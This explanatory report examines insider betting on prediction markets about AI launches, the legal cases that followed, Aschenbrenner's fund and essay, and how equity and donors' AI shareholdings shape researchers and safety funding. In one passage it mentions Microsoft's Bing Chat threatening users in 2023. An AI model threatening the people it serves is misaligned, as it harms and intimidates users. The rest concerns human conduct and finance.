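Polymarket's trades are recorded on Polygon, a public blockchain. Anyone can see which account, or "wallet", made each trade, when, and for how much, but not who owns the wallet. An analyst can list every wallet that bet on a product launch, check when each one first appeared and what else it had traded, and identify those that look unusual.

The financial data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI in 60 wallets since March 2023, based on factors including the age of each account, its trading history and the significance of the investment. The positions included bets on the release dates of the video generator Sora, the model GPT-5 and OpenAI's web browser. In the 40 hours before the browser launched, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Matt Saincome, who runs Unusual Whales, said the clustering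 of the suspicious bets gave them away.

The 13 new wallets may belong to fewer than 13 people, since one person can open several. An experienced trader might also use a new wallet for privacy. New accounts also appear around big launches because the event attracts people who haven't used a prediction market before. The bettors may all have followed the same rumour, which could have started with a journalist or a business partner rather than an employee. The most useful missing number is how many new wallets bet on the wrong outcome, because the 13 winners would look much less remarkable if another 13 had lost.

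Another flagged bet shows why good timing doesn't prove that a trader knew the result. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. The bet made over $16,000, and the wallet was never used to bet again. But newspapers were already reporting talks about his return, and the board was still resisting. An insider might have judged the odds better than the public, but could not have known the result.

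A flag is weaker evidence of insider trading if the method often flags other bets by mistake. Suppose insiders place 100 of 10,000 bets, and the method catches 60 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 bets, or 198, then 23% of the flagged bets come from insiders. If it wrongly flags 0.2%, the figure is 75%. There appears to be no published error rate for the Unusual Whales method, so the 77 positions are leads to investigate, not a count of insider trades.

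### The Google case and others

Prosecutors have given far more detail about Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he used information from an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" to bet under the name AlphaRaccoon. From 15 October to 4 December 2025, he allegedly risked about $2.75 million and made $1.2 million. One winning bet was that the singer D4vd would be Google's most-searched person of the year.

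Prosecutors charged Google engineer Spagnuolo in May 2026 with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and a court released him on a $2.25 million bond, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued him the same day. The CFTC wants him to give up the profit, pay penalties and stop trading, according to FX News Group's *CFTC charges Google employee with insider trading on Polymarket*. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the case as the first over insider trading on prediction markets against an employee of a public company.

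These bets concerned Google's search data, not its AI work, but the case is relevant to labs because their staff could use the alleged method just as well to bet on a release date. In September Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss the charges, and it appears not to have ruled by early December.

The case furthest along is that of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier whom prosecutors accuse of using classified information to bet that US forces would capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He allegedly turned $33,000 into more than $400,000 (Tupikova, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, 2026), which implies that he paid an average of about eight cents for each dollar of payout. His trial opened in New York in December, where his lawyer denied that Van Dyke had used inside information (Associated Press, *Lawyer denies US soldier used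 inside information to bet on Maduro's capture*, 2026).

Exchanges themselves also punish users. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that Kalshi, a rival of Polymarket, banned a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast and a former candidate for governor of California in February 2026. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, describes three more cases that Kalshi brought in April against political candidates who had bet on their own campaigns.

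| Person | Alleged or confirmed conduct | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employee | Used the company's confidential information on prediction markets | OpenAI dismissed the employee |
| Google engineer | Bet on search rankings using internal data | Faces criminal and civil cases; has asked for dismissal of the charges |
| US soldier | Bet on a military operation using classified information | On trial; denies using inside information |
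| MrBeast's video editor and a former candidate for governor | Insider trading, according to Kalshi | Kalshi banned both |
| Three political candidates | Bet on their own campaigns | Two settled with Kalshi; one contested the case |

### Which law covers a bet?

The CFTC relies mainly on Rule 180.1, which bans fraud in connection with futures, other commodity trades and swaps. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that the rule creates no general duty to disclose inside information. A trade is usually illegal only if the trader deceptively obtained or used confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. This is close to the misappropriation theory that applies to an engineer who buys a supplier's shares.

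Commodities law gives companies more freedom to trade on what they know about themselves, since that knowledge is often their reason for trading. An airline may buy oil futures because it knows how much fuel it will need, and it doesn't have to tell the seller. By the same reasoning, a lab that bet on its own release date would not be misusing anyone else's secret.

A lab that bets on its own release date could choose the date to suit its bet. Levin and colleagues treat influence over an event as a separate risk from confidential information, because someone who can affect the outcome could manipulate the market. The CFTC's enforcement staff warned about both risks in February 2026. According to Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026), the staff listed both direct and indirect influence, so the warning could apply to an engineer who can delay a release as well as to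 the executive who sets its date.

Exchanges can ban more than the law does. For example, an exchange could bar all of a lab's employees from trading contracts about the lab's products, and would then not need to prove what each of them knew. Levin and colleagues say that some platforms already prohibit conduct that US authorities may be unable to prosecute.

The hardest legal question is whether a bet is a swap. In law, that category is much wider than the share swaps hedge funds use, and includes contracts that pay out on an event with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. Spagnuolo's lawyers argue that treating a bet on search rankings as a swap would also turn a charity raffle or a local ping-pong match into a financial instrument, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

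Prosecutors in the soldier's case say contracts on Maduro's capture are "inherently economic", Tupikova reports in *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (2026). The court left the question for trial. A bet on when OpenAI will release a model should be easier to classify as a swap than a bet on a singer's popularity, because a release can affect the revenue of OpenAI, its competitors and its customers.

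Spagnuolo also argues that US law doesn't apply to an Italian citizen in Zurich who used a non-US platform. The law firm Akin Gump considers this a hard case for the government, which has not alleged that anyone on the other side of his contracts was in the US. This defence would be much weaker for a lab employee who placed bets from San Francisco, even though Polymarket's international site bars US users.

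His third argument is that the information had no commercial value to Google. This matters for the wire fraud charge, which requires that he took something that counts as property, whether or not the bets were swaps. In 2025 the federal appeals court that covers New York overturned the conviction of a former employee of OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who had bought items before the site featured them. The trial judge had wrongly told jurors that the information could be property even if it had no commercial value to OpenSea. A lab could more easily show that its release plans have commercial value, since rivals would like to know them, and it could show this even more easily for its chip orders.

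The CFTC's authority over these markets is in dispute. States want to regulate sports contracts as gambling, and courts disagree about whether federal law stops them. In July 2026 a federal court in New York refused to block the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets* (2026).

In June 2026, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* proposed rules that would let the agency consider whether an exchange has safeguards against the misuse of secrets, such as excluding groups likely to have inside information, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. Kalshi had recently said it would require some users to disclose their employer, the payments news site PYMNTS reported. Those disclosures would help Kalshi find lab staff who bet under their own names,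 but not those who ask a friend to place the bet.

### Do insiders make these markets more accurate?

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, told Axios in 2025 that the platform "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". When an insider buys a contract, its price rises, and everyone who sees the price learns something about what the insider knows. Banning insiders therefore seems perverse if the purpose of a prediction market is to predict, because they know the most.

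That information costs the people on the other side of the trade money. Suppose a contract has a 50% chance of paying $1, and one trader in ten is an insider who knows the answer. The rest buy or sell at random. To break even, a dealer has to sell the contract for 55 cents and buy it for 45 cents, because the insiders always pick the winning side. An ordinary trader then loses five cents per contract on average. If three traders in ten are insiders, the dealer's prices become 65 and 35 cents, and the ordinary trader's average loss rises to 15 cents.

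More insiders make the price more accurate. In the first market, buyers must outnumber sellers by 11 before the price implies a 90% chance of the event. In the second, a margin of four is enough. But ordinary traders who keep losing money may leave, which makes trading with those who remain even riskier. If they all leave, the insider has nobody to bet against and no reason to reveal what they know. The dispute is therefore partly about how many insiders a market can have before other people stop trading.

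How much the public gains from knowing sooner also matters. Bets from new wallets on OpenAI's browser could have revealed the launch at most 40 hours early, which was of little use to anyone except gamblers and competitors. An early sign that a lab was hiding a dangerous fault would be far more valuable. But an employee who bet on that fault would profit from keeping it secret while buying, and perhaps from letting it get worse.

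Kalshi says it bans insider trading, and its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose it (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Polymarket has also become less welcoming to insiders and has referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department. Gizmodo suggests that the industry has changed its tone because prediction markets want corporate partners, and companies do not want their staff selling secrets.

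### From bets to shares

The OpenAI case weakens the assumption that well-paid lab staff won't trade on secrets because they have too much to lose. Someone willing to bet on a release date might also buy a supplier's shares before an order, and might think that safer because fewer people would notice. But one dismissal is no basis for estimating how many employees do either.

Bets and shares also suit different people. The soldier allegedly gained about $367,000 on a stake of $33,000. An investor would have needed $2.8 million to gain as much from the 13% rise in RUM Group's shares after its computing contract. Call options would reduce that sum, but an employee with modest savings and one precise secret can still make far more from a good bet. Few prediction markets are large enough to affect the returns of a fund with billions of dollars, so the cases are weak evidence about hedge funds,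 including Situational Awareness.

Outsiders would find suspicious share trades much harder to spot than suspicious prediction-market bets, because brokerage accounts don't appear on a public ledger. No company like Unusual Whales can search them for purchases made just before a chip order. So the lack of published suspicions about lab staff buying suppliers' shares is not good evidence that it doesn't happen.

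Regulators can identify who bought shares more easily than who placed a prediction-market bet, because brokers must identify their customers, while a wallet may have no name attached. Small share purchases are still easy to miss. If exchanges and prosecutors make betting riskier, some insiders may switch to suppliers' shares, much as Mehta and colleagues found more informed trading in linked companies after prosecutions for ordinary insider trading.

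## Do financial stakes change what AI researchers say and study?

Financial stakes probably do change what AI researchers say and study in some cases, but nobody appears to have published a study comparing what researchers say with what they own. The evidence is better in medicine, where studies paid for by a company tend to favour that company. For AI, there are counts of company affiliations, the dispute over Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, and jumps in several companies' share prices when his fund disclosed stakes in them.

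Researchers with a financial stake in AI might promote what they own, choose topics that suit their investments, or stay silent about problems that would lower the value of their equity. They might also sincerely believe something partly because believing it is profitable.

| Influence | Evidence that would show it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting what one owns | Public claims that are rosier than private ones; sales soon after a claim raises the price | The researcher bought the shares because she already held the view |
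| Choosing what to study | A change of topic after gaining a stake, larger than among similar researchers without one | A new job brought different data and more computing |
| Staying silent | Warnings that come only after people sell or leave; contracts that punish criticism | Ordinary confidentiality, or nothing to warn about |
| Sincere belief shaped by interest | Views that shift after someone gains or loses a stake by chance | Working at the company taught her something |

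Sincere belief is the hardest of these to detect, because a sincere person says the same thing in private as in public. The best test would be a case where people gained or lost a stake for reasons unrelated to their views. Anthropic's listing comes close, because its staff can sell their stock only in stages, on dates they do not choose. Someone could record what employees say about AI risk before and after each date. If those who sold became more critical than those who kept everything, that would be some evidence that the stake had influenced their views, though people who already had doubts would be more likely to sell.

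### Did Aschenbrenner write the essay to sell the fund?

The essay is a good test case for promotion because it urged the US to build AI infrastructure quickly and stay ahead of China, and its author's fund would profit if that happened.

Aschenbrenner was open about his investment firm. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released the same day as the essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told listeners before the first question that his guest was launching the firm, and named four backers. But an official who received only the essay from a colleague might not have known about the firm.

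In the interview, Aschenbrenner predicted how large the biggest training clusters (groups of chips that work together on one model) would become. The last column counts chips in units of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.

| Year | Power | Cost | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.1 gigawatts | Billions of dollars | 100,000 |
| 2026 | 1 gigawatt | Tens of billions | 1 million |
| 2028 | 10 gigawatts | Hundreds of billions | 10 million |
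| 2030 | 100 gigawatts, over 20% of US electricity production | A trillion dollars or more | 100 million |

If he was right, chip makers and power companies were about to get enormous orders. The forecast is also specific enough for others to check, and the cost he forecast for 2026 fits Epoch AI's later estimate that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front.

Many AI safety researchers felt that he had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that some people who worry about human extinction "basically think he sold out". Another former OpenAI researcher said that he either no longer thought the risk was a big deal or was "arguably being disingenuous".

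A third possibility is that someone thinks AI is dangerous, expects it to arrive soon whatever they do, and wants money and influence before it does. Sholto Douglas, the Anthropic researcher and friend of Aschenbrenner's, defends him on roughly these lines. He calls the fund a "theory of change" because it gives Aschenbrenner a credible voice in finance by showing that he backs his beliefs with his own money. Aschenbrenner may also have had a plainer reason. One investor in the fund asked why he was starting a hedge fund and not a venture capital firm, and was told that AGI would affect the economy so much that only the most liquid markets would let an investor profit fully from it.

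The timing suggests that Aschenbrenner sincerely believed his argument. He previewed parts of it to OpenAI's staff before he had a fund, and he still predicted superintelligence in 2028 after the fund collapsed in July 2026. But he was also considering raising new money in 2027, so a confident forecast was still in his interest. Some former colleagues speculated that he had been preparing the fund while still at OpenAI, because it launched only two months after his dismissal. Goldman reports no evidence for this, and even if he had been, he could have honestly held the views behind the fund.

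Other critics accept Aschenbrenner's forecast but object to how he used it. One former OpenAI researcher said that many people agreed with his arguments but disapproved of "raising money based off AGI hype, even if the hype is justified". Effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good, has had much influence on AI safety, and its members often admire people who earn money to give away. But a former strategist in the movement thought Aschenbrenner's fund was so large that it was "meaningfully providing capital" to the race he had described.

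The strategist had a point, at least about the deals in which the fund put money directly into AI companies. In June 2026 the fund helped anchor a $1.6 billion financing for SharonAI, the Australian company that rents out AI computing, which planned to install up to 40,000 Nvidia processors. The fund had also taken part in Anthropic's fundraising in February 2025. By contrast, someone who buys Micron shares on the stock exchange pays the previous owner, and Micron gets nothing directly.

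Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, praised the essay as "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read". But he feared that people in Washington who wanted to speed up AI whatever the consequences would use it, even if Aschenbrenner did not share their view. That concern would apply equally if Aschenbrenner had owned no shares.

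The evidence fits sincere belief better than a cynical sales pitch, but it can't show whether the prospect of a fund made him more certain. His financial stake matters more for his advice than for his forecast, because anyone can count the gigawatts that labs use in 2028, but nobody can easily check whether it was wise to race China. If governments follow the advice, they also help the forecast come true.

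### When a disclosure moves the price

Aschenbrenner can now prompt other people to buy a share without recommending it. On 30 June 2026 a Schedule 13G, the form in which a passive investor reports owning more than 5% of a listed company, showed that his fund had raised its stake in SharonAI to 19.9%. Benzinga's *SharonAI Stock Soars After Former OpenAI Researcher's Fund Increases Stake To 19.9%* (2026) reported that the shares were up 5.62% at $85.55. That implies a rise of about $4.55 a share, or about $25 million on the 5.4 million shares the fund reported, which included some it could buy using warrants.

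The filing may not have caused all of the rise, because SharonAI announced the same day that its $1.6 billion financing had closed. The fund's interest was also already known. HoldingsIntel, a site that tracks 13F filings, lists 796,108 SharonAI shares in the fund's portfolio at the end of March, when the price was $22.73. The stock closed on 30 June at $84.66, nearly four times the March price, after losing about a fifth of the day's jump.

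Other disclosures in 2026 give a better idea of the effect.

| Date | Company | What the fund disclosed | Rise in share price | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May | HIVE Digital, a bitcoin miner moving into AI | New stake | 34% by mid-morning | Strong revenue growth, already public |
| 18 May | T1 Energy, a renewable energy manufacturer | New stake | 20% by mid-morning | Revenue above forecasts, already public |
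| 28 May | Nebius, which rents out AI computing | Stake of about 5% | 9% | None reported |
| 30 June | SharonAI | Increase to 19.9% | 5.6% | Closing of a large financing |

The events of 18 May come close to a natural experiment, because the same 13F covered many companies. Moadel (2026), in *HIVE Digital Rockets 34%, T1 Energy Jumps 20% on Aschenbrenner Buzz*, notes that other companies in which the fund had raised its stake did not rally. CleanSpark hardly moved, Riot Platforms fell 2%, and CoreWeave fell almost 6%. Bitcoin had also fallen over the previous few days, so it doesn't explain HIVE's jump.

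*Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* lists HIVE and T1 Energy as new stakes, although Moadel doubted that they were in the filing at all because the news had spread through a social media post. The new stakes help explain the pattern. Investors already knew that the fund liked CoreWeave, so they learned little from a larger holding, but HIVE and T1 Energy were surprises. Both companies were also small, so a modest number of eager buyers could move their share prices.

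Nebius was much larger. Nishant (2026) reports for Reuters that the fund was its biggest shareholder, with 12.41 million shares worth $2.6 billion the day before the 9% rise. If that stake was 5% of the company, the rise added about $4.7 billion to Nebius's value, including more than $230 million for the fund. Nebius shares had gained 162% that year, so a 9% rise in one day was less unusual than it would be for an ordinary company, but Nishant mentions no other trigger.

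People may follow the filing because they think Aschenbrenner understands AI companies better than they do, or they may copy him without thinking much about the company. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn* reports that the trading platform Autopilot added a feature in 2026 that lets users mirror the fund's disclosed positions. Nebius's higher price should have lasted if investors learned something true about the company, and slipped back after they finished buying if they only copied the fund, but one-day price reports can't show which happened.

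Although an accurate, legally required filing is not promotion, it gives a famous investor an opportunity that most investors lack. The investor could buy shares in a small company, wait for the filing, and sell to people who copy the trade, who would not learn of the sale until the next filing. No report suggests that Situational Awareness did this, and a holder of 19.9% would have trouble selling quickly without pushing the price back down. But the episode shows that a public figure's reputation can change the value of their holdings, even if AI has not advanced.

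### The price of speaking

Equity gives people a reason to stay quiet even when no contract requires it. Suppose a former employee has $1 million of shares in a lab and knows about a safety problem that would lower the share price by 5% if it became public. Speaking up would cost her $50,000. If she had signed an agreement to forfeit all her equity for criticising the company, it would cost her $1 million.

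According to Valyu, Aschenbrenner gave up about $1 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 rather than sign non-disparagement agreements that would have stopped him talking about the company's safety practices. Valyu, which sells search tools, is a secondary source, so the sum and terms are uncertain. If the account is right, it is evidence that he doesn't just say whatever pays best, though a much larger fortune could still influence someone who made that choice.

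The effect of such agreements is also hard to see, because the public hears from people who refuse to sign and seldom from those who accept. If ten people leave a lab and nine sign, outsiders hear one critic and cannot tell whether the other nine had criticisms too.

At Anthropic, the shares alone could give staff a strong reason for caution about what they say. The mean stake is $44 million, so a 5% fall in the price would cost an employee with that stake $2.2 million, which is more than many people earn in a lifetime. Most warnings would have a much smaller effect on the price, or none. Equity also gives staff a reason to fix problems, because a disaster would hurt the share price more than a delayed release would. Staff are therefore likely to favour raising a problem inside the company over telling the public. That may be enough if managers listen, but if they don't, the people with the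 best evidence also have the most to lose by publishing it.

Companies can stay silent for reasons unrelated to their employees' investments. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft fixed the problems without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. They think a report would have helped other researchers but not Microsoft's public relations. An engineer there might have said nothing simply because her employer hadn't given her permission to speak.

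### Company ties in AI research

Bosten and Kleinberg studied the affiliations of authors of language-processing papers, but not their shareholdings. They downloaded papers published since 2000 by the field's main conferences, workshops and journals, extracted each author's affiliation, and classified it by looking for company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd". Over the whole period, 16,226 papers (27.65%) had at least one author at a company.

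The share of papers with company ties stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, then rose to a peak of 36% in 2022. It was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's leading conferences, but only 18% at workshops, where researchers often present narrower work. Companies may produce more of the best papers, or the conferences may prefer the kind of work companies do. Only 1,574 papers had only company authors, so roughly nine in ten papers with company ties also had authors from elsewhere.

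This shows that companies are closely involved in the research, but not that they bias it. The rise could come from the cost of computing. A university group that cannot afford to train a large model may need a company's chips, and its choice of topic then depends on what the company will support, even if no one in the group owns shares.

Casper and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found far more emphasis on performance than on users' rights or ethical principles. That emphasis could also reflect the culture of the field, since engineers tend to like making things work better and would probably do so without a financial stake.

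Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a stronger test, comparing the same authors' papers before and after they join a company. Suppose 40% of a group's papers deal with the harms of AI, and this falls to 25% after they join. If the figure for similar researchers who stayed at universities falls from 40% to 35% over the same years, joining a company would explain about ten percentage points of the change. But the new employees also have a salary, a manager and new equipment, as well as equity. Isolating the effect of equity would require comparing companies that pay mostly in shares with companies that pay mostly in cash.

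Casper and colleagues also examined an influential policy paper, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), which argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. The paper did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including Databricks and Together.ai. Regulation could affect all of these companies.

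In October 2024 the paper's authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the views were personal, but they did not name the companies. Casper and colleagues called the missing disclosures a failure to meet ethical standards, since a policymaker might have read the paper differently with that information.

They are right about disclosure, but the finding is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because they picked the paper as an example of company influence rather than at random. It also doesn't show that the five changed the paper's argument. Twelve other authors signed the same text, and people with no money in AI companies often want strong evidence before they support new laws.

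Casper and colleagues compare such calls for evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' attempts to delay regulation. They put a politician's 2024 letter on AI next to a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is a fair reason for suspicion, but the same argument can still be right about a particular AI law, depending on the evidence for that law.

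### What carries over from medicine

Medical researchers have compared the results of studies with and without company funding. Bosten and Kleinberg cite evidence that studies funded by drug companies tend to favour those companies, including a 2017 review from Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies. They also cite a study of randomised trials, which found that lead investigators with financial ties to a company were more likely to report positive results.

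In nutrition research, the ratio of favourable to unfavourable conclusions was about seven times as high in articles on studies fully funded by industry as in articles without industry funding. If the independent articles were split evenly between favourable and unfavourable conclusions, about 88% of the industry-funded ones would be favourable.

These are still correlations. A drug company may pay for large trials mainly when earlier tests look promising, so its trials could succeed more often without any bias. It may also leave disappointing results unpublished, so the literature as a whole could mislead doctors even if every published study is honest.

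Publication bias is the part most likely to apply to AI labs. A lab that tests its own models can decide which results to publish, just as a drug company can. Researchers can also overstate or understate how certain a finding is, and Bosten and Kleinberg note that either could benefit a company. For example, a lab might sound too certain about a model's abilities and too uncertain about its risks.

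The size of the effect in drug trials does not apply to AI research. A drug trial usually tests whether one product works better than another treatment or a placebo, and the company paying for the trial sells the product. An AI researcher with Nvidia shares may be studying a model's honesty, which is only distantly connected to Nvidia's profits.

The direction of any bias is also harder to predict than in drug research, where a company wants its drug to look safe and effective. A report that an AI model is alarmingly good at hacking could lower share prices by making regulation more likely, or raise them by convincing investors that the technology is powerful. Aschenbrenner's essay was both a warning and a reason to buy chip shares, so it would be hard to classify in a study that only counted favourable and unfavourable statements about AI.

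### Do stakes make forecasts better?

There is a good argument for wanting forecasters to have money at risk. Investors lose money when they are wrong, which gives them a reason to check the facts and change their minds, while someone who only writes about AI can be wrong for years and keep an audience. Douglas makes this argument in defence of Aschenbrenner, who had almost all of his wealth in the fund. Readers may also wonder whether a forecaster who predicts a boom in chips but hasn't invested in them believes the prediction.

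The argument is strongest when the forecaster bets their own money, keeps the investment until the result is known, and cannot influence the price. It weakens with each condition that isn't met.

Managing other people's money makes reckless bets more attractive. For example, a manager might have $1 million of her own in a $100 million fund and take 20% of her clients' profits but none of their losses. If she bets the whole fund on something equally likely to gain or lose 50%, the fund makes nothing on average. But a win earns her $500,000 on her own money and $9.9 million from her clients, while a loss costs her only $500,000. The bet is worth an average of $4.95 million to her, all at her clients' expense. If most of her wealth were in the fund, a loss would be more painful, but she could still make much more from a win than she could lose.

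Investors can also make or lose money long before anyone knows whether their forecast was right. Aschenbrenner told Patel that models would be as smart as the smartest experts by 2027 or 2028. His fund made enormous gains up to June 2026 and collapsed in July, but neither result showed what models would be able to do in 2028.

A financial stake is no evidence that a forecaster believes her forecast if she can profit by persuading others. Suppose an analyst owns $1 million of a supplier's shares and privately thinks they are overpriced. She publishes a confident forecast, the price rises 9%, as Nebius's did, and she sells. She makes $90,000 from a forecast she did not believe, at the buyers' expense. Deliberately misleading them could be fraud, but it is hard to prove that someone did not believe a prediction. A promise to hold the shares for several years would make her forecast more credible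 than the size of her stake does.

Even an honest long-term investor has a financial reason to be careful only about questions that affect the value of her investments. Shares in SK Hynix lose value if labs need less memory than expected, so owning them gives her a reason to forecast memory demand carefully. They don't give her the same reason to be careful about whether the models are safe or whether a race with China makes war more likely, because even if AI eventually caused a catastrophe, the shares might do very well until then.

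## How far do AI safety organisations depend on the share prices of AI companies?

AI safety organisations are mostly nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, study how to control them, or advise governments. Their largest donors so far, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, made their fortune from Facebook. In 2023 about a quarter of the assets of the couple's foundation were invested in companies that build or supply AI, so a halving of those share prices would have cut its assets by only about an eighth. The next large donors will probably be Anthropic's founders and staff, whose wealth depends on a single AI company. Safety organisations are therefore likely to depend much more on AI share prices in future.

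### What Good Ventures owns

Moskovitz and Tuna give through a foundation called Good Ventures. It has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and works closely with Coefficient Giving, a funder and adviser called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising* describes Coefficient as a limited liability company with several affiliated nonprofits. A limited liability company doesn't have to publish what it owns.

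Good Ventures Foundation's tax return for the year to June 2023 lists $2.4 billion of shares among total assets of $5.9 billion.

| Holding, June 2023 | Value | Share of total assets |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $278 million | 4.7% |
| TSMC | $226 million | 3.9% |
| ASML | $135 million | 2.3% |
| Seven other makers of chips, memory and chip-making equipment | $220 million | 3.8% |
| Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon | $542 million | 9.2% |
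| Total | About $1.4 billion | 23.9% |

Good Ventures held 41 times as much Nvidia stock as Apple stock, although Apple was then worth about three times as much as Nvidia, so it was not simply following the market as an index fund would.

The foundation also seems to have chosen these shares rather than received them as gifts. Moskovitz gave it $1.9 billion of listed securities on 15 June 2023. During the year it sold about $2 billion of listed securities, with a taxable gain of $1.8 billion, which suggests that it sold most of his gift and reinvested the money. It paid $1.56 million to Value Aligned Research Advisors, an investment manager in Princeton, but the tax return doesn't show which shares that firm picked or why, and whoever chose the Nvidia shares may simply have expected them to do well.

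The return does not list Anthropic, but it does list a few private companies, including the fusion company Helion and Impossible Foods, so a direct stake in Anthropic would probably have appeared. Another $2.3 billion of investments is listed only by category, such as $353 million in hedge funds and $173 million in venture capital. Any of those funds could have owned Anthropic shares.

Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic personally in 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* states that he and Tuna moved a $500 million Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, but no tax filing or statement by the couple appears to confirm this. If it is true, the couple can no longer profit from that stake, though the size of their future grants still depends on its value.

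### From a share price to a grant

US law requires a private foundation to spend roughly 5% of the value of its investments on charity each year. Good Ventures' minimum for that year was $197 million after some adjustments. If its AI shares had doubled in value, adding $1.4 billion, its annual minimum would eventually have been about $70 million higher.

The foundation spent $338 million, far above the minimum, so its directors' decisions affected its spending more than the rule did. It gave $17.9 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and $9.2 million to the Center for AI Safety. Many of the other grants went to work on global health and farm animals.

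A foundation's directors can be generous more easily when its shares rise. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* shows that the foundation's assets grew to $7.9 billion by June 2024. Gifts and spending explain only part of the increase, so investment gains must have contributed about $1.7 billion. Nvidia's share price almost tripled in the 12 months to June 2024. If the foundation kept all its Nvidia shares, it gained about $530 million on them, more than the $377 million it spent on charity that year.

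A crash would have had a smaller effect. If every company in the table had lost half its value in June 2023, the foundation would have lost 12% of its assets. This estimate excludes whatever its hedge funds and venture funds owned, as well as the couple's personal wealth, which they could have used to top up the foundation.

The share of the field that relies on this money is harder to establish. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" but gives no percentage. It estimates that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change, about 20 times as much as on AI safety and security. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security in 2024. Other funders are growing. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors,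 directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

Many of Coefficient's best grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from any one source. Each dollar they lose from another donor can therefore reduce what they accept from Good Ventures by about a dollar. Suppose a policy group with a $10 million budget takes no more than half of it from Good Ventures. If its other donors own AI shares and cut their gifts from $5 million to $4 million after a crash, the group can accept only $4 million from Good Ventures too. Its budget falls by $2 million, although Good Ventures was willing to give as much as before.

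### The Anthropic money

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Nearly all of that wealth is in Anthropic, so the value of the pledges depends on the value of the company. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, cites a *Forbes* estimate that each founder held about 1.8% of the company. The table uses 1.8% throughout, so it probably understates the 2025 figure, because the founders are likely to have owned more then.

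| Value of Anthropic | Combined value of the seven pledges |
|---|---|
| $60 billion (January 2025) | $6 billion |
| $380 billion (February 2026) | $38 billion |
| About $1 trillion (autumn 2026) | $101 billion |
| $500 billion, if the price halved | $50 billion |

The pledges rose in value by more than $90 billion in under two years without any new promises. If the share price halved, they would lose $50 billion, at least 65 times what philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2024.

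Most of the money won't go to AI safety. Many of Anthropic's staff have links to effective altruism, whose members also give to malaria prevention and animal welfare. Other staff give to politicians. Transformer counted $401,250 in donations by Anthropic employees to four candidates who favour AI regulation. Some staff may give little. Dario Amodei and two other prominent people at Anthropic have publicly promised to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities, but the promise isn't legally binding.

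If Anthropic's staff donated even a small part of their equity, funding for AI safety would increase greatly. Before the company's listing in November 2026, staff could sell shares only when the company arranged it, as it did in February with an offer that let them sell up to $6 billion of shares. On the first day of trading, they could sell 10% of their $232 billion of equity. If they all did so and gave a tenth of the proceeds to AI safety, they would give $2.3 billion, three to five times the field's entire philanthropic income in 2024.

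Anthropic is also giving stock. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, mentions a "5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). If that means 5% of the whole company, the contribution is worth almost $50 billion.

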